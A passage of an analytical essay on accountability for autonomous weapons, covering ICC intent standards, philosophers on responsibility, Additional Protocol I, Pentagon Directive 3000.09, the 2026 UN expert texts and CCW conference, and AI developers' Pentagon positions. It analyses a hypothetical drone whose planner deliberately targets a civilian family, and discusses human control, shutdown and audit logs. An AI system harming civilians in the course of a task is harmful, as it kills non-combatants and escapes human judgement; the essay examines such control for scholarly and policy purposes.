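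The ICC has narrowed its definition of intent. In 2007, pre-trial judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, accepted that someone can intend a result if he foresees a risk of it and reconciles himself to it. Other judges rejected this in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba. In 2014 the court's Appeals Chamber settled on "virtual certainty", a standard far above a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian.

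Lawyers who want to include recklessness point out that Article 30 applies only "unless otherwise provided", and argue that the older law on attacking civilians provides otherwise. Their opponents reply that the drafters of the Rome Statute chose the word "intentionally" instead of the protocol's "wilfully". They also worry that a lower standard would turn ordinary misjudgements into war crimes, since commanders can hardly fight without risking civilian lives.

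That worry is reasonable, but the strict standard gives commanders a reason not to ask about errors. A commander who never learns the error rate cannot be virtually certain of what follows from it. A recklessness standard requires only that she knew of some risk, which she would find harder to deny.

The ICC's 2019 judgment against Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, may narrow the gap a little. The trial judges held that an attack without the necessary precautions can count as an attack on civilians. Launching a drone without looking at its test results seems to be a failure to take such precautions, though the prosecutor would still have to prove the commander's intention. National courts can also convict people of lesser offences that don't require an intention to harm, such as negligent killing or dereliction of duty.

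### Can anyone justly answer for the deaths?

Robert Sparrow thinks the difficulty is moral as well as legal. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he argues that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for that responsibility and rejects each.

The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case the army accepted that risk. The more a machine learns and chooses for itself, the less its programmers can predict or control what it does. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for everything their children do after leaving home. The commander gave the order, as she might with a missile that sometimes goes astray. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, he thinks it becomes unfair to blame her. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. He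 concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, and compares them with child soldiers, who also have enough autonomy to kill but too little to be held responsible.

The argument is strongest for machines whose behavior nobody could have predicted. It is weaker for a depot drone built as a BDI agent, because a model checker could have found the plan in variant A before the drone flew. A court or an employer could hold that specific failure against an engineer who skipped the check, or an official who approved the drone without asking for it. The checks are poorer for a neural planner, but people still decided to arm it, and they can answer for that decision even if they could not have foreseen the particular attack.

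Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller defend the use of armed robots in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They reply that responsibility is not the crucial question. Engineers build things to a tolerance, a stated level of failure that the public accepts. If a bridge built to a proper standard collapses in a storm more violent than the standard covers, there may be nobody to blame, but that does not make it wrong to have built it. The builders are to blame if they ignored the standard. Simpson and Müller think armed robots can be permissible on the same basis, provided their use distributes the risks of war fairly, and that the public therefore has a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

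Setting a maximum failure rate works well for variant C. A regulator could limit how often a drone may mistake civilians for fighters, and the family might be safer under that rule than under nervous soldiers. It works less well for variant A, because a regulator who accepts that one drone decision in 195,000 will use a family's death as a means has to explain why anyone should tolerate that kind of failure at all. Simpson and Müller could reply that the family is dead in either case, but a defender of double effect would not accept this so readily.

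George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Academy, also thinks that machines cannot commit war crimes but can only malfunction or make mistakes. He therefore argues that designers, manufacturers and commanders should test a weapon until it is at least as reliable as a human in obeying the law, and that they should be held responsible for recklessness or negligence if they field it too early.

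Lucas's approach puts the duties on people who can carry them out, but it needs a court willing to enforce them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over defective designs. A contractor escapes liability if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. So if the army approves a specification that doesn't account for people under a collapsing wall, a proof that the drone meets it could help the manufacturer escape liability.

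States have a broader duty under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a party to a conflict to pay compensation, if the case demands it, for violations by members of its armed forces. The family's relatives might get money this way without anyone proving a crime, although in practice their own government would usually have to press the claim.

### Precautions and reviews before an attack

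Most of the law that applies to the depot drone concerns what people do before anything goes wrong. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists precautions for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must also call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

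The last duty is hard to meet if the drone flies without a radio link to avoid jamming, because the commander cannot call it back when the children come home from school. She can program it to check again for civilians before firing and abort if it detects any, or she can restrict the mission to a time and place where little is likely to change. If neither precaution would be enough, she should not send the drone.

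Article 36 of the same treaty applies even earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would forbid using the weapon in some or all circumstances. For a rifle, the reviewers mostly ask what the bullet does, because the soldier decides whom to shoot. The depot drone takes over part of the soldier's job, so its reviewers also need evidence about how it picks targets, where it does so and what errors it makes. The treaty does not create an international inspector or require states to publish their reviews. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

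Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. EJIL: Talk! explains that the definition the UN's group of experts adopted in September 2026 covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be *functionally integrated*, which would have excluded, for example, a weather station whose data is useful to a missile battery but not needed for it to fire. In a modern network, one sensor may spot the target, another may confirm it, and whichever aircraft is nearest may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. The post suggests that states might therefore have to review equipment that is not a weapon, merely because it may contribute to an autonomous attack, and adds that it is unclear whether the experts meant this. Reviewers of the depot drone might have to include a language model in a distant data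 centre that suggests targets, and repeat the review whenever the model changes.

### The American testing rules

The best-known national rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023, and its February 2026 contract with OpenAI still cited that version.

The directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they reach the troops. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from it, including certain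 supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

The directive's testing rules are fairly demanding. Testers must check the hardware and software, then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask for further instructions. Testers must check that the weapon still works safely after any software change, including changes that come from machine learning. The directive sets no minimum number of trials and no maximum error rate, so officials could in principle approve a drone after far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of clean trials that a serious claim of "never" would need.

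The directive mentions only human intentions. It defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to hit, including excessive collateral damage. Variants A and C would therefore both count as unintended engagements, even though in A the drone's software aimed at the family on purpose. A tester would treat the two alike, because the directive has no separate test for what the planner was trying to do.

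Articles 36 and 57 concern predictable effects, feasible checks and human judgement. A proof like Fisher and Dennis's could help a weapons reviewer, as evidence that one part of the drone will behave predictably, but it would not answer the legal question by itself.

### What states have put in writing

The December 2025 draft from the UN's group of experts (the GGE on LAWS) is the most detailed international text on autonomous weapons, and it takes a similar approach. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This is in addition to the ban on making civilians the object of an attack.

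Under the draft, states should make sure people understand what a weapon can and cannot do. They should run realistic simulations, train the operators, and review the weapon again if a modification significantly affects how it selects targets. They should also reduce bias in the data and people's tendency to trust a machine too readily (automation bias).

The provisions on control would affect the depot drone most. Under them, states should limit the kinds of target a weapon can attack on its own, and the number, duration and area of those attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, even by learning, and either someone should be able to switch it off in time or it should be able to disable itself. These are mostly recommendations, but a drone that met them could hardly carry out variant A, because its mission would not include the house.

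States then changed the text before adopting it in September 2026. The ICRC wanted to restore a rule, already missing from the July version, that would have restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The rule would have excluded buses, since a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the time a drone finds it. The ICRC also asked for a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would forbid the depot drone from firing on guards, and so prevent variant C.

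In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explains some of the later cuts. He dropped a paragraph that dealt with manufacturing, among other matters, because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapons. It is difficult to ensure that they do, he said, so the new wording requires only that they can. A commander might therefore meet the new requirement without having learned how the weapon works.

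The adopted definition is also narrower than it looks. In a United Nations transcript from the following day, the chair distinguishes a specific group of targets chosen by personnel, such as a particular enemy formation, from a category of targets from which the system chooses. Only the second clearly falls under the definition. A drone sent only to destroy one depot that its commander picked might therefore fall outside it, but the depot drone discussed earlier is covered because it may also decide which guards to shoot.

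According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the result a week later and said that the text still required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

### How the November conference ended

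The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with this text. Decisions need consensus, so any one of the 128 states can block them.

A clear majority wanted a treaty. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 supporters, though Jurist describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that a smaller group of over 70 states accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. Three weeks before the conference, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW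 committee chair proposes* (2026) treats as evidence of broad support for international controls.

Russia and the United States were the main opponents. The Russian delegate had said in September that existing law covers these weapons, that there is no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Türkiye had also put on record that the experts' work should not lead to a binding instrument. China's delegate asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

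The majority lost ground on the last night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank from a protocol to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three those words were gone. The conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and left its legal force to be decided later.

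The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. Løvold calls it a process in which Russia and the United States each keep a veto over binding rules. His description seems more accurate, though they already had that veto. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had suggested in August that opponents of a treaty might still want the experts to agree on a text, because agreement would keep the talks going inside the convention indefinitely. November's outcome fits that prediction rather well.

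### What the developers said

Some of the companies whose models might run such weapons were clearer about reliability than the diplomats. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one of them on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not object to them in principle. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon instead designated the company a supply-chain risk.

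OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same week. It listed directing autonomous weapons among the uses it would not allow, and said it would provide its models only through the cloud, not on devices at the front where they might run a weapon. The contract language it published is weaker, because it forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy *requires human control*. Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgement, which need not mean a human decision about each target. The restriction to the cloud may therefore prevent more of these uses than the clause about weapons does.

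Both companies had commercial and political reasons for what they said, and their models have improved a good deal since February. But a manufacturer deserves to be taken seriously when it calls its own product too unreliable for a particular job, even though saying so does it some harm. Amodei's complaint was also about reliability and judgement, and he did not suggest that Claude might want to hurt civilians.

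### Why one army cannot inspect another's software

Even if the diplomats agreed on a binding rule, or every state promised to install verified software that never intends harm to non-combatants, the family beside the depot would be relying on an enemy's promise. The enemy would have little way to show that it had kept that promise.

Inspectors can count missile silos from a satellite, but a drone that waits for a pilot's command and one that fires on its own may be the same aircraft with different software, which a technician can change in minutes. Inspecting the software would mean handing over its source code, which would also show an opponent how to deceive the recognition software or jam the controls. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the experts' report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft had included only a voluntary exchange of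 practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

Cryptography offers a partial way round this. A state could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret program has some agreed property without revealing the program. Such proofs require a lot of computation for large programs, and both sides would first have to agree on the property. The proof also would not establish that the drone runs the same program. To check that, inspectors would need access to the drone's computer, initially and after every update.

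Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that states could instead check attacks afterwards, to show that a human had decided to fire. An army would keep a detailed record of each engagement and give an international body a hash, a short code computed from the record. If investigators later asked about a strike, the army would have to produce a record that matched the code, so it could not rewrite the record in the meantime. It could still have falsified the record before computing the code, or left the strike out altogether. For the depot drone, such a record could include what the cameras detected, how the software labelled the people in the yard and which plan it chose. Investigators could then begin to tell variant A from variant C, but only after the strike had killed the family, and only if the army responsible agreed to release the record.
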